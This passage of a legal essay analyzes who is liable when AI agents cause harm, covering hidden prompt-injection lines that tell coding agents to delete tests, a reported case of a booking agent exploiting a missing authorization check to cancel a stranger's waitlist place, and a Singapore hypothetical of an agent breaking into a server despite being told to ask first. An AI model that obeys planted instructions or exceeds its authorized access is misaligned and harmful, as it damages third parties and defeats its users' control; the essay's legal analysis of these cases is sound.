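Another part of the CFAA fits the case better. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization, and damage includes the loss of data. Lawyers could dispute whether publishing a library counts as transmitting a command to each person who installs it, and a prosecutor would have to prove that Link intended the damage. German criminal law, which is more likely to apply to him, also punishes the unlawful deletion of other people's data. It covers offenses committed "through another" as well as attempts, so a prosecutor might not need a victim who lost files, but would still have to prove intent.

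### Why the author's act may not excuse the vendor

Kilovaty also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects ordinary text, such as a name, and the database runs it. In both attacks, a program treats a stranger's text as an instruction. He uses the comparison to show that the attacker is guilty, but it is also relevant to judging the company whose system lets the attack through.

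Programmers have long been able to prevent SQL injection reliably by sending commands and user input to the database separately, so that it doesn't run the input as a command. A company that omits this defense today is careless, no matter how malicious the attacker is. AI models, however, take in instructions and other text together, and no method separates them completely. Kilovaty accepts that no system can be fully protected, though he adds that AI platforms will have to improve their security. A vendor therefore can't reasonably have a duty to build an agent that nobody can mislead.

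A vendor can have a duty to limit what a misled agent does. Snyk advises users to run coding agents in a restricted environment, to withhold permission to change files while tests run, and to treat anything a tool prints as untrusted. Without relying on the agent to recognize every trick, a vendor could make most of these precautions the default, or have the agent ask before it deletes files not mentioned in its task.

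Researchers have warned about prompt injection since 2022, so a vendor can hardly call such text a surprise. If misleading text is a danger that a careful vendor would guard against, the same principle applies as with the decorator's unlocked door, and the author's act doesn't excuse the vendor, even if it is deliberate or criminal. A vendor has a better defense if it took the usual precautions and an unusually clever attack got past them, because it may not have been careless.

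Claude Code's refusal would matter here too, because in many American states a buyer who claims that a product's design is defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. An agent on the market that rejects a crude deletion order is good evidence that other vendors could have built one, although a single refusal doesn't prove that the agent would refuse every time. Snyk listed the liability of vendors whose agents obey such orders among the open questions.

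### An invented case with a real loss

The following case is invented. A programmer at a company that sells appointment software to dental clinics asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs the tests and reads the report, in which a library has printed a hidden instruction for AI agents to delete every test. The library's author hoped agents would follow the instruction, but in his release notes he said only that AI agents were unwelcome. The agent's vendor knew that printed text could mislead the agent, but let it delete files without asking permission. The agent deletes the tests. The company restores most of them from a backup, but the programmer hadn't backed up her last six weeks of work, and rewriting it costs $40,000.

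Suppose the vendor's lawyer tells the jury that the line is like a spring gun in a garden. Jurors who accept this comparison will ask who set the gun, what he hoped it would do and whether he put up a notice. They will see the agent as the visitor who touched the wire and will hardly consider its design. The author's lawyer instead compares the agent to a voice-controlled office shredder that starts whenever anyone in the room says "shred". Jurors who accept that comparison will ask why the manufacturer sold a machine that responds to any voice, and they will see the author as one of many people who could have started it.

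The percentages here are as invented as the case, but they show what such a change of view could do under comparative fault.

| Party | Spring gun | Voice-controlled shredder |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 70% ($28,000) | 40% ($16,000) |
| Vendor | 15% ($6,000) | 45% ($18,000) |
| Company, for the unsaved work | 15% ($6,000) | 15% ($6,000) |

No published experiment appears to have asked people to rate a content author alongside the user, the vendor and the model, so nobody knows how much, if at all, real jurors' judgments would shift. Carro and Lagnado's bank stories allow a rough guess. When a user ordered the hacking, participants blamed him most, a developer that had ignored its own tests somewhat less, and the AI much less. An author who gives the order might similarly rank near the top. But participants may fault an AI more for obeying a stranger than for obeying its own user, and they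 might blame the vendor for that. A useful experiment would vary whether the instruction was concealed and whether the agent asked before deleting, and would collect both separate blame ratings for each party and shares of blame totaling 100%.

Both lawyers describe part of the case correctly. The author set out to destroy strangers' work, and the vendor's failure to ask before deleting doesn't excuse that. The vendor sold a product that it knew a stranger could misdirect, which would have been careless even if this author had never written the instruction. A juror who blames both heavily still has to divide 100% of the blame between them, but 15% seems too little for a vendor whose competitors' agents would have refused.

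The comparison might matter less to the company than to the author or the vendor. The American Law Institute recommends that someone who is liable for failing to protect another person from a deliberate wrong should also be liable for the wrongdoer's share. Not every state follows this, and the vendor's contract with the company may limit what it owes. Where the rule applies, the company can collect $34,000 from the vendor under either comparison, since the author's and the vendor's shares add up to 85% in both columns. The vendor then has to recover the author's share from him, and he gives his software away and may have little money. The company could lose out if the spring gun comparison persuades a jury that the vendor is not at fault at all, because then only the author would owe it anything.

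## An agent that broke into a booking system: user, vendor or no one?

In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from the waitlist for a gym class. As far as anyone has reported, nobody had told it to do that, whereas in the jqwik dispute, anyone looking for a culprit could start with the man who wrote the instruction. In the gym case, people could blame the user, the companies behind the agent or the company whose booking software let it happen, or conclude that nobody was at fault.

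### What happened at the gym

The user, a Melbourne man whom most reports call only Andrew, used OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that he ran on Anthropic's model Claude, to book his workouts. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent first got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The agent found that the booking software had, in its words, "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations", and it cancelled the place of the first person on the waitlist, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

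He asked the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. In a message quoted by Cyber Daily, the agent explained that the stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the list. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the agent bumped someone from the class itself. But the agent's message refers to a waitlist, and so does a notice about the incident from ASD (2026), the Australian government's cybersecurity agency. So the stranger probably lost a good chance of a place in the class.

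Almost everything known about the incident comes from Andrew and his agent's messages. He works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, which made many readers suspicious. The company that runs the booking software declined to discuss "specific security matters", which neither confirms nor refutes his story. Neither Information Age nor The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* mentions a lawsuit, a police investigation or a response from Anthropic. Andrew had his agent email the software provider about the flaw.

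OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the case was "pretty fun" and that any similar software could have done the same, which moves the blame from OpenClaw to the model. He added that the latest models from the top laboratories "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour", which moves it towards whoever chose an older model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, although Steinberger said nobody had told him which it was.

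The Next Web compared the agent's apology to a contrite junior employee's and wrote that the gym had left its door unlocked. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio described a fire, with the user's goal as the "trigger" and the AI's autonomy as the "accelerant". Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, pointed out that software is not a legal person and so cannot be liable. The Next Web took this as a sign of a legal vacuum, but that doesn't follow, because the law can hold a person liable for harm done by something that can't be sued. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for a bite.

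To make the proposals for filling the supposed vacuum easier to compare, assume the stranger had to pay $60 for a class elsewhere.

### An employee who never goes off duty

Lior proposes treating an AI as its principal's employee. The stranger would then only have to show that the agent did something that would be wrong for a human assistant to do, which is easy to show here, and that it acted within the scope of its employment.

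Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an employee's act is outside the scope of employment if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A florist's driver who hits a cyclist while delivering flowers to a wedding is acting within that scope. If he hits a cyclist while driving the van to the beach on his day off, he is outside it, and the florist owes nothing as his employer.

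An employee who disobeys orders can still be acting within the scope of employment. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and damaged it. His employer had given its drivers printed orders not to do this, but it still had to pay because the driver was trying to win passengers for his employer.

The cancelled waitlist place looks much like the blocked bus. The agent had no use for the place itself and cancelled it to move Andrew up. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes his blog: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." This description seems fair, but it would hurt his defense, because trying to help the employer is what keeps an employee's wrong within the scope of the job. Ordering the agent to respect the gym's rules would not have protected him either.

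His best argument is that some courts also ask whether the act was the kind of thing the employee was hired to do. If the agent's job was "booking classes by the usual means", breaking in falls outside it. If the job was "getting Andrew into classes", cancelling someone else's place is part of the job, done badly. The facts don't determine which description is right, so anyone who compares the agent to an employee also has to choose how to describe its job before reaching an answer.

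The scope rule limits an employer's liability for human employees because they have lives of their own. Lior observes that an AI has no such life and works for its principal whenever it is switched on. She expects the trouble to come from "excessive loyalty", where an AI takes bizarre or extreme measures to complete its task. She wrote this six years before the gym incident, which fits the description well. With no private activities to exclude, the scope rule would do little to limit liability for an AI, and Andrew could be held responsible for more of his agent's behavior than the florist is for her driver's.

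That assumes Andrew is the employer. Lior considers two ways to identify the principal. Under the first, which she takes from Israeli law, it is whoever sent the agent on the task, which was Andrew. Under the second, it is whoever is most able to monitor, supervise and guide the agent. She prefers the second, which fits her argument about incentives. In 2020 she was thinking of AI built for a single purpose, and expected few candidates. But with OpenClaw, Andrew controlled the tasks and permissions, OpenClaw's developers wrote the software that carried out the actions, and Anthropic had trained the model that chose them.

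In 2026, Lior told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share. This is consistent with her test of control, but most people will infer from the word "employee" that whoever gave the order is responsible. If Andrew pays for the harm, he has a reason to restrict the agent's permissions or buy insurance, whereas a laboratory that pays can change how the model behaves for every user at once.

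An Australian court would have trouble adopting Lior's proposal. In 2024, in a case about a priest, the High Court of Australia refused to extend vicarious liability beyond employment to relationships that resemble it. An AI agent is not legally an employee, so the proposal would probably need an act of parliament.

### A product with inadequate training

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks lawyers exaggerate how different AI is. In his view, AI is enough like traditional products that courts need targeted adjustments to existing law rather than a new system. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice, for instance, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have done with better treatment.

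One of Herbosch's adjustments concerns the two main kinds of defect. A cracked lemonade bottle has a manufacturing defect because it differs from what its maker intended. If every bottle has glass too thin for the pressure inside, the design is defective. In much of the United States, only design claims require proof of a safer alternative. Herbosch concedes that this division fits AI badly, but argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

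If Claude's training included too few examples of leaving other people's bookings alone, the stranger could then claim against Anthropic without having to propose a better design. The classification is somewhat strained, because every copy of a model has had the same training, so a gap in the data is more like thin glass than a crack. She would also find it difficult to prove that the examples were too few. Members of a Singapore working group on AI agents pointed out that nobody can say how many examples it takes to train a model "properly", and that a claimant may find it nearly impossible to identify what went wrong.

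She might do better to argue about design after all. Steinberger's remark that newer models usually refuse such behavior suggests that a safer alternative is possible. Anthropic could reply that the alternative didn't exist when it released the older model, and that Andrew chose which one to run. The second reply is weak against the stranger, who didn't choose the model. Herbosch similarly distinguishes a driver who decides to use a self-driving car from a hospital patient who doesn't know that an AI is involved in her care. The stranger is in the patient's position, and a warning in the terms of use would at best tell Andrew about a risk that she bears.

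The product comparison points to a sensible party to hold responsible, but it probably gets her no money. Australian consumer law counts software as goods, but it makes manufacturers pay for injuries and damage to other property, and a lost place in a queue is neither. American product law also excludes most purely financial losses. A vendor that worried only about product claims would work hardest on agents that could injure someone or wipe a disk, and might do little to prevent losses like hers.

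Without strict liability for defects, the stranger would have to show that a company had been careless. The law professor Ryan Calo expects American courts to usually require this, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. He told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Lior added that a court can sometimes infer fault without looking inside the model, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. When a booking assistant cancels a stranger's place, however, the same inference does not show whether OpenClaw's developers or Anthropic had been careless. This problem is less likely to arise with a car, which usually comes from one manufacturer.

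### A legal agent with several principals

An employee is a legal agent whose work the principal controls in detail. A principal's liability for other legal agents is narrower. If a homeowner hires an independent estate agent to sell her house, she is generally liable for his wrongs towards strangers only if she authorized them, appeared to authorize them or adopted them afterwards. The proposed legal agent in the Workday case was a company, but here it would have to be the software itself, which raises two objections.

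The first objection is that software cannot consent, and the *Restatement*'s definition of agency requires the consent of both sides. Lior accepts that the idea of consent is problematic for AI, but replies that the law requires no particular formalities and sometimes allows agency to be inferred from the circumstances. The objection would be stronger if Andrew were trying to sue his assistant. A human agent's consent binds him to be loyal and careful towards his principal, and software can neither make that promise nor pay for breaking it. But the stranger is suing Andrew, the principal, who did agree to use the assistant, so the assistant's lack of consent is a poor reason for him not to pay.

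A more serious objection is that the agent has no single principal. The firm that trained a human estate agent doesn't prompt his next sentence during a viewing, but an AI agent's actions depend at once on the model's training, the software that connects the model to its tools and the user's request. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, told Information Age that OpenClaw gives a model tools and browsing "without strong guardrails". If she is right, Andrew supplied the goal, and the developers of the model and of OpenClaw supplied most of the method. Lior allows for more than one principal, but the comparison was meant to identify the person who answers for the agent, and with several principals it no longer does.

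If a court did treat Andrew as the principal, the case would depend on what he had authorized. A principal authorizes what a reasonable legal agent would think he wanted. No reasonable assistant would read "book me a class" as permission to break into anything. "Can you move me up the waitlist?" is less clear, since it's hard to think of a legitimate way for a customer to move up a waitlist. Andrew also didn't adopt the result afterwards, because he tried to reverse it.

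A rule based on authority would also reward users for being vague. A user who names only the goal authorizes less than one who spells out the steps, but leaves the agent more room to do harm.

### Singapore's almost identical test case

About three months before the gym story appeared, the Singapore working group published nearly the same case as a hypothetical in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), issued by IMDA, the government authority that convened the group. A woman called Alice asks her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into it. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

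Alice had told the agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was such an action, but that she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

The group had more than twenty members from government, universities, law firms and industry, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most thought contract and negligence law could deal with many such cases, though claimants would find them very hard to prove. The group recommended no particular rule, but its analysis of Alice's case is the closest thing to a legal opinion on Andrew's.

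To win in negligence, a claimant must first show that someone owed her a duty of care. The group doubted that the assistant's provider had a close enough relationship with strangers to owe them one, even if it was best placed to prevent the harm, because it could then owe a duty to the whole world. Andrew was arguably closer to the claimant he displaced, because both were waiting for the same class. The gym was closer still, because she was its customer and may have had a contract with it. She had no contract with Andrew, OpenClaw or Anthropic.

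Next she has to show that this person fell below a reasonable standard of care. The group judged each party by what it controlled. A model developer can train its model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose where this fails. The provider of the assistant can test it and require the user to approve an action. Users can set clear limits and monitor the work, though the group thought constant monitoring might be too much to ask. The owner of the outside system can secure it.

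Alice's cloud service, in the invented case, had taken the usual security measures, but the gym's booking software in the real case apparently let any customer cancel anyone's place. A person with little technical skill could have found that flaw too. The booking company is like the decorator who left a client's door unlocked, yet none of the usual analogies for the AI agent draws attention to the company.

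Finally, the stranger must show that the harm was foreseeable, and the group made a distinction that helps with this. Under negligence law, the *type* of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, a boy knocked a lamp in, and an explosion burned him. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children play. The group's example is a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The theft may be a surprise, but any company that lets software trade can foresee financial loss.

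In the gym case, the type of harm is a lost booking, and anyone can foresee that a booking agent may cancel something by mistake. The manner in which it happened, through an unprotected interface, doesn't matter. A defense lawyer would describe the type more narrowly, as the loss of a *stranger's* booking through a break-in. IMDA's group admitted that the line between type and manner can be fine. The group was also unsure about Alice's case, because breaking into a server is such an extreme thing for a personal assistant to do.

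The agents' own words are doubtful evidence in both cases because, as the group warned, the reasoning a model writes down may not accurately reflect the process that led to its action. Alice's agent left a record of its reasons, and Andrew's wrote, "I should have been more careful with the test". Coming from a human assistant, that apology would be close to a confession. It makes the agent sound like an employee who knew better, but it is not good evidence of who could have prevented the harm.

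The group also discussed a case in which everyone was careful but the agent still caused harm. Negligence law would leave the victim to bear the loss. To avoid this, some members favored strict liability for a defined set of companies, perhaps with one company paying the victim first and recovering shares from the others. Others objected that careful and careless companies would pay alike, and that users would have less reason to act responsibly. One reply to the first objection was that even a careful company had released the agent knowing it was unpredictable.

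Some members drew another comparison, to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a landowner's reservoir burst into a neighboring mine and the landowner had to pay without proof that he had been careless. An agent that exceeds its instructions does seem to escape in a similar way. Other members disliked the implication that AI agents are inherently dangerous. The comparison also makes it easy to overlook a choice about whom to blame. The rule holds liable whoever "brought" the water there, and for an agent that could be Andrew, who installed it, or the companies that released it.

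For the stranger's $60, the proposals compare as follows.

| Approach | Who pays | What she must prove | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Andrew if the employer is whoever set the task; an AI company if it is whoever controls the agent | A wrongful act within the scope of the job | Users restrict or insure their agents; companies retrain them |
| Product | Probably nobody, since her loss is purely financial; for injury or property damage, the maker | Inadequate training data or an unsafe design | Makers concentrate on physical harm and damaged property |
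| Legal agent | Andrew, if he authorized or adopted the cancellation | What his request allowed | Users give fewer instructions, or vaguer ones |
| Negligence | Any party that owed her a duty and was careless, perhaps the booking company first | Duty, carelessness, causation and a foreseeable type of loss | Each party takes care over what it controls |
| Shared strict liability | One of a defined set of companies, which then recovers shares from the others | That the agent caused the loss | Companies test more; users may take less care |

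In practice she will probably recover nothing under any of them, because few people sue over $60 and she may not know why her name disappeared from the list. Liability gives companies little reason to prevent such small harms unless a regulator or a group of victims pursues many of them together.

### What the user could have foreseen

Andrew gave his AI agent a harmless task, booking a gym class. He did not ask it to look for security flaws, and he could not have forbidden a method that had never occurred to him. Watching every click would have defeated the purpose of having an assistant. IMDA's group suggested judging people who use such general-purpose agents by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, which would protect most of them. Participants in the bank-hacking experiments were unsure how much a user who had asked only for money could have foreseen.

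This defense fits Andrew's first request better than his second. He could move up the waitlist only if someone ahead of him left it or lost their place. By the time he asked, the agent had booked him classes beyond the gym's limit. If he had noticed this, he had some warning that it would break the gym's rules. He also sells AI for a living, and courts can expect more foresight from people with special knowledge. These facts suggest that he should have asked how the agent would move him up, though they don't show that he wanted a stranger removed.

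The usual reply to a claim of surprise is that the behavior stops being surprising once enough people have read about it. The gym story spread widely, and PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* used it to explain how agents go beyond their instructions. It was one of several such stories that year. Information Age reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents of AI models hacking outside systems. Australia's prime minister said in September that an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a public health website (*'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, from the American network ABC News, 2026).

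Courts judge foresight as of the time of the act, so the publicity about Andrew's case cannot count against him, though it will make it harder for the next user who tries the same thing to claim surprise. Earlier stories had described agents that deleted data or got around security measures, but a person can use an assistant without following technology news.

Even then, a user can know that agents sometimes misbehave without knowing what to do about it. Some members of IMDA's group argued that anyone who uses an unpredictable agent can foresee that something unforeseen will happen. By that standard, foreseeability would not distinguish careful users from careless ones, and the only way to avoid blame would be not to use an agent. In the path model of Malle and colleagues, blame also requires that the person could have prevented the harm.

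ASD's official advice is that individuals use agents only for "low-risk, non-sensitive tasks", but most people would say that booking a gym class fits that description. More usefully, ASD also recommends that a person review and approve what the agent does, particularly where its actions may involve outside services or other users. Someone who had followed that advice would have seen the cancellation before it happened.

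The same reports count more heavily against vendors. The failures were in AI companies' own products, and a vendor can study many incidents and change its product, while a user may read about one or two.

Knowledge matters even more in criminal law. Australia's federal offense of unauthorized access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. Andrew apparently learned only afterward how the agent had moved him up. If he had then asked it to remove the next person too, he could not have claimed that he didn't know how it worked.

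Alice told her agent to ask first, which is more than the reports say Andrew did. That is about as much care as a non-technical user can take. If the agent ignores the instruction, most of the blame for what it does next belongs to the companies that built and trained it.

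## Laws that settle the question in advance: California, Colorado and the EU

Unlike the Singapore working group, lawmakers in California, the European Union and Colorado have already adopted rules. California bars defendants from blaming the AI itself. The EU classes software as a product, and Colorado specifies how to divide fault between the company that builds a decision-making system and the company that uses it.

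### California removes one excuse

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, has barred defendants since January 2026 from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The ban applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which covers the vendor, a company that adapts the vendor's model, the deployer and the user.

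If the gym incident had happened in California, Andrew could not have argued in court that the agent, and not he, cancelled the stranger's place. The section lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so he could still have argued that an ordinary user wouldn't expect a booking assistant to break into anything. He could also have pointed to the booking software's missing checks, since the section allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity."

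The section rules out comparing the AI to an independent person whose decision comes between the defendant and the harm, but it doesn't prescribe another comparison. A plaintiff can still call the agent a tool, an employee or a defective product, and has to prove whatever that claim requires. Because the ban applies only to defendants, a plaintiff may also tell the jury how independently the agent acted, for instance to show that the vendor had released something it couldn't control.

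It is hard to say how much defendants have lost, since they may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They can't use a log showing that the agent chose the break-in by itself as an excuse, but they can offer it as evidence that the break-in was unexpected, and a judge may have to explain that difference to a jury. Such evidence could also hurt their case, because jurors may take an AI's unexpected conduct as a sign of inadequate safeguards, as Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*.

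The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that there were no examples of the excuse succeeding when lawmakers acted. The only attempt it describes is Air Canada's. It quotes a BBC article that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but the phrase comes from Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument. One of the bill's sponsors argued that the public could not wait decades for courts to reject the excuse.

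Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, said they understood the bill's aim but feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. Senators amended the bill on September 2, 2025 to clarify its effect on defenses and evidence, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). The final text protects evidence on those three points.

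The wording may not cover the content author. Someone who plants a line in a web page has neither developed nor modified the agent that reads it, so a court would have to decide whether he "used" it. If he didn't, he could be the only defendant free to argue that the agent acted by itself. That argument probably wouldn't help him much if he had wanted the agent to obey the line.

The phrase "any other person or entity" could also cause trouble. A judge who let the vendor list the AI agent as an "entity" at fault would revive the defense that the law forbids. But Claims Journal (2026) reports that Delaware officials have proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously. If such a firm operated the agent, a Californian defendant could presumably blame the firm. The victim could then sue the firm, though it might have very little money.

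### The EU chooses the product

European lawmakers did choose an analogy, treating AI as a manufactured product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Manufacturers are strictly liable for damage caused by defects in their products.

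The directive treats a firm that sells someone else's agent under its own name as a manufacturer, so the accounting firm in the bakery example would count as one. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and that could include the company that trained the agent's model. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the product's importer. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would probably not apply to jqwik's author.

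A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, its interaction with other products and any cybersecurity requirements. A product is not defective just because a better one exists. A European claimant therefore couldn't win just by showing that a competitor's agent had refused the same hidden instruction, although the refusal might help show what people are entitled to expect.

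The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise. These rules ease the problem of proof that IMDA's group raised.

The most important rule for prompt injection is in Article 13, which says that a company's liability may not be reduced or removed because a third party's act contributed to the damage along with a defect. Suppose a family's AI agent looks up a recipe on a page where a prankster has hidden an order to delete all photographs, and the agent deletes the family's. If the agent is defective, the vendor owes the family full compensation, however malicious the prankster was. National law may let the vendor recover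 some of the money from him, but the vendor has to find him and bears the risk that he can't pay. Under the general rules on superseding causes, the vendor could have argued that a stranger's deliberate wrong ended its responsibility.

The vendor would therefore focus on denying the defect, and analogies could influence the court on that question. The vendor's lawyer might compare the agent to a kitchen knife, which isn't defective merely because a burglar can pick it up. The family's lawyer might compare it to a front door that opens for anyone who asks. The door is the better match, because the agent is supposed to take orders only from the family. But nobody can expect a door to withstand every burglar, or an agent to resist every trick. The family's stronger argument is that the agent should have asked before deleting anything.

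The vendor would get little help from the directive's "development risk" defense, which applies if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to *discover* the defect. Researchers have described prompt injection for years, so the weakness was discoverable even if nobody knew how to fix it. The vendor also can't exclude its liability in its terms of use. A court may reduce the compensation if the family was also at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning.

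The directive compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, so the family could claim for its photographs, but the bakery could not claim for its invoices. It also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts companies that sell agents under their own brand, which are strictly liable, with JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear financial losses caused by an AI agent.

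### Which EU countries are ready

The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Member states have until December 9 to write it into national law, and until they do, an injured person generally can't rely on it against a private company. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had prepared drafts and seven had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

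Germany has since joined the states that are ready. Hausding (2026) reports in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that parliament scheduled the final vote for October 8, and a coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the bill had passed. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules apply from December 9 to apps, software and AI systems. Austria will almost certainly be late, since Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that its government had not yet put a bill before parliament on December 4. At least four states were therefore ready in early December, and others may have finished since Reed Smith's count.

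National laws will also differ a little. The directive lets states drop the development risk defense under certain conditions, and Finland, which has long had no such defense, will continue without it. Finland and Sweden have also proposed making it easier to presume a defect, which Reed Smith thinks may conflict with the directive.

### Colorado divides the fault

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people in seven areas, including jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

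If someone sues under the state's discrimination laws over such a decision, the court must divide fault among developers (the vendors) and deployers "based on their relative fault". The vendor is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to, and the system materially influenced the decision. Suppose a landlord buys software advertised for ranking rental applicants, and it puts those with guide dogs last. The landlord and the vendor can both be liable. If the landlord had instead ranked applicants with software meant only for translating leases, this rule would not make its vendor liable.

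Colorado's law names vendors directly, so an applicant there would not need Mobley's legal-agent theory, but she would still have to sue under an existing law. The new law exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning, a category similar to Judge Lin's spreadsheet.

Colorado also limits how far vendors and deployers can decide by contract who finally pays. It voids clauses that make one company cover liability arising from the other's own discriminatory acts, though both may still buy insurance. The law contains a broader version of California's ban, under which using an automated system is no excuse for breaking any state or federal law.

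Courts may find "fault" difficult to apply, because disparate-impact claims like Mobley's don't require it and the law has no rule for comparing the fault of two companies when neither was careless.

### One loss of 100,000 under three laws

The three laws cover different kinds of claim, so comparing them fairly requires a case that could fall under all three, such as this invented one. In March 2027, a deaf woman asks a small private clinic for an eye appointment and mentions that she needs a sign-language interpreter. The clinic uses an AI agent that its vendor advertises for ranking appointment requests by urgency. The agent consults a web page where someone has hidden an instruction for AI agents to put deaf patients last, and it follows the instruction. Nobody at the clinic checks the ranking. The woman waits six weeks and loses the sight in one eye, which costs her 100,000 dollars or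 euros in treatment and lost earnings.

We assume that a court assigns 50% of the fault to the content author, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the clinic. We also assume that the author has no money or can't be found, and that the agent came onto the market in January 2027. For the EU, we assume that the agent is defective. For Colorado, we assume that the ranking is unlawful discrimination and that the law's exemptions for some health-care providers don't apply.

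In California, she would sue the vendor and the clinic for carelessness. The state's general rule makes careless defendants jointly liable for a victim's financial losses, so she can collect the full 100,000 from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. Each defendant would owe only its own share of any compensation for pain. Neither can defend itself by saying that the agent decided to delay her. The vendor can still argue that it took reasonable precautions, or that the author's act was unforeseeable.

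In an EU country that has adopted the directive, she would sue the vendor, which would be liable for 100,000 regardless of the author's 50%. The clinic is not a manufacturer, so it would owe nothing under the directive unless it had put its own name on the agent. She could still sue the clinic for carelessness under national law.

In Colorado, the new law's provision on dividing fault mentions only developers and deployers. If the court takes this literally and leaves the author out, 50 points of fault remain, 30 for the vendor and 20 for the clinic, so the vendor pays 30/50 of the loss, or 60,000, and the clinic pays 40,000. If the court instead counts the author under the state's general rules, which usually limit each defendant to its own share, the vendor pays 30,000, the clinic pays 20,000, and she is unlikely to recover the other 50,000.

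Suppose instead that the vendor had taken every reasonable precaution, so its share of the fault is zero, but the agent is still defective under EU law. The table shows the most she could collect from each company in both versions of the case, assuming the Colorado court leaves the author out. She cannot collect more than 100,000 in total.

| | California | EU directive | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
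| She must prove | Carelessness | A defect that contributed to her injury | Unlawful discrimination |
| From the vendor, if careless | 100,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| From the clinic, if the vendor was careless | 100,000 | Nothing | 40,000 |
| From the vendor, if careful | Nothing | 100,000 | Nothing |
| From the clinic, if the vendor was careful | 100,000 | Nothing | 100,000 |
| Excuse removed | The AI acted by itself | A third party contributed | An automated system was used |
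| Main excuse left | The harm was unforeseeable | The agent was not defective | The vendor did not intend this use |

### Whether the rules come too early

The industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress called AB 316 premature and predicted that it would stifle innovation and increase liability, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The objection is weak against AB 316 because California has not chosen a category for AI, plaintiffs must prove as much as before, and companies can still argue that they were careful.

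The objection has more force against the EU's choice. In the invented case, a careful vendor pays 100,000 for an injury that began with a stranger's actions, and may respond by charging more or by not selling to clinics at all. The usual reply, close to Lior's argument about incentives, is that the vendor can improve the product and spread the cost over its customers. That reply is convincing for a large AI company but less so for Januschewsky, who builds his own software with Claude Code and was about to start testing his first app with outside users. He thinks the new liability matters more to small software firms than the EU's AI Act does. The person who offers an app commercially is its manufacturer, even if a coding agent wrote most of it.

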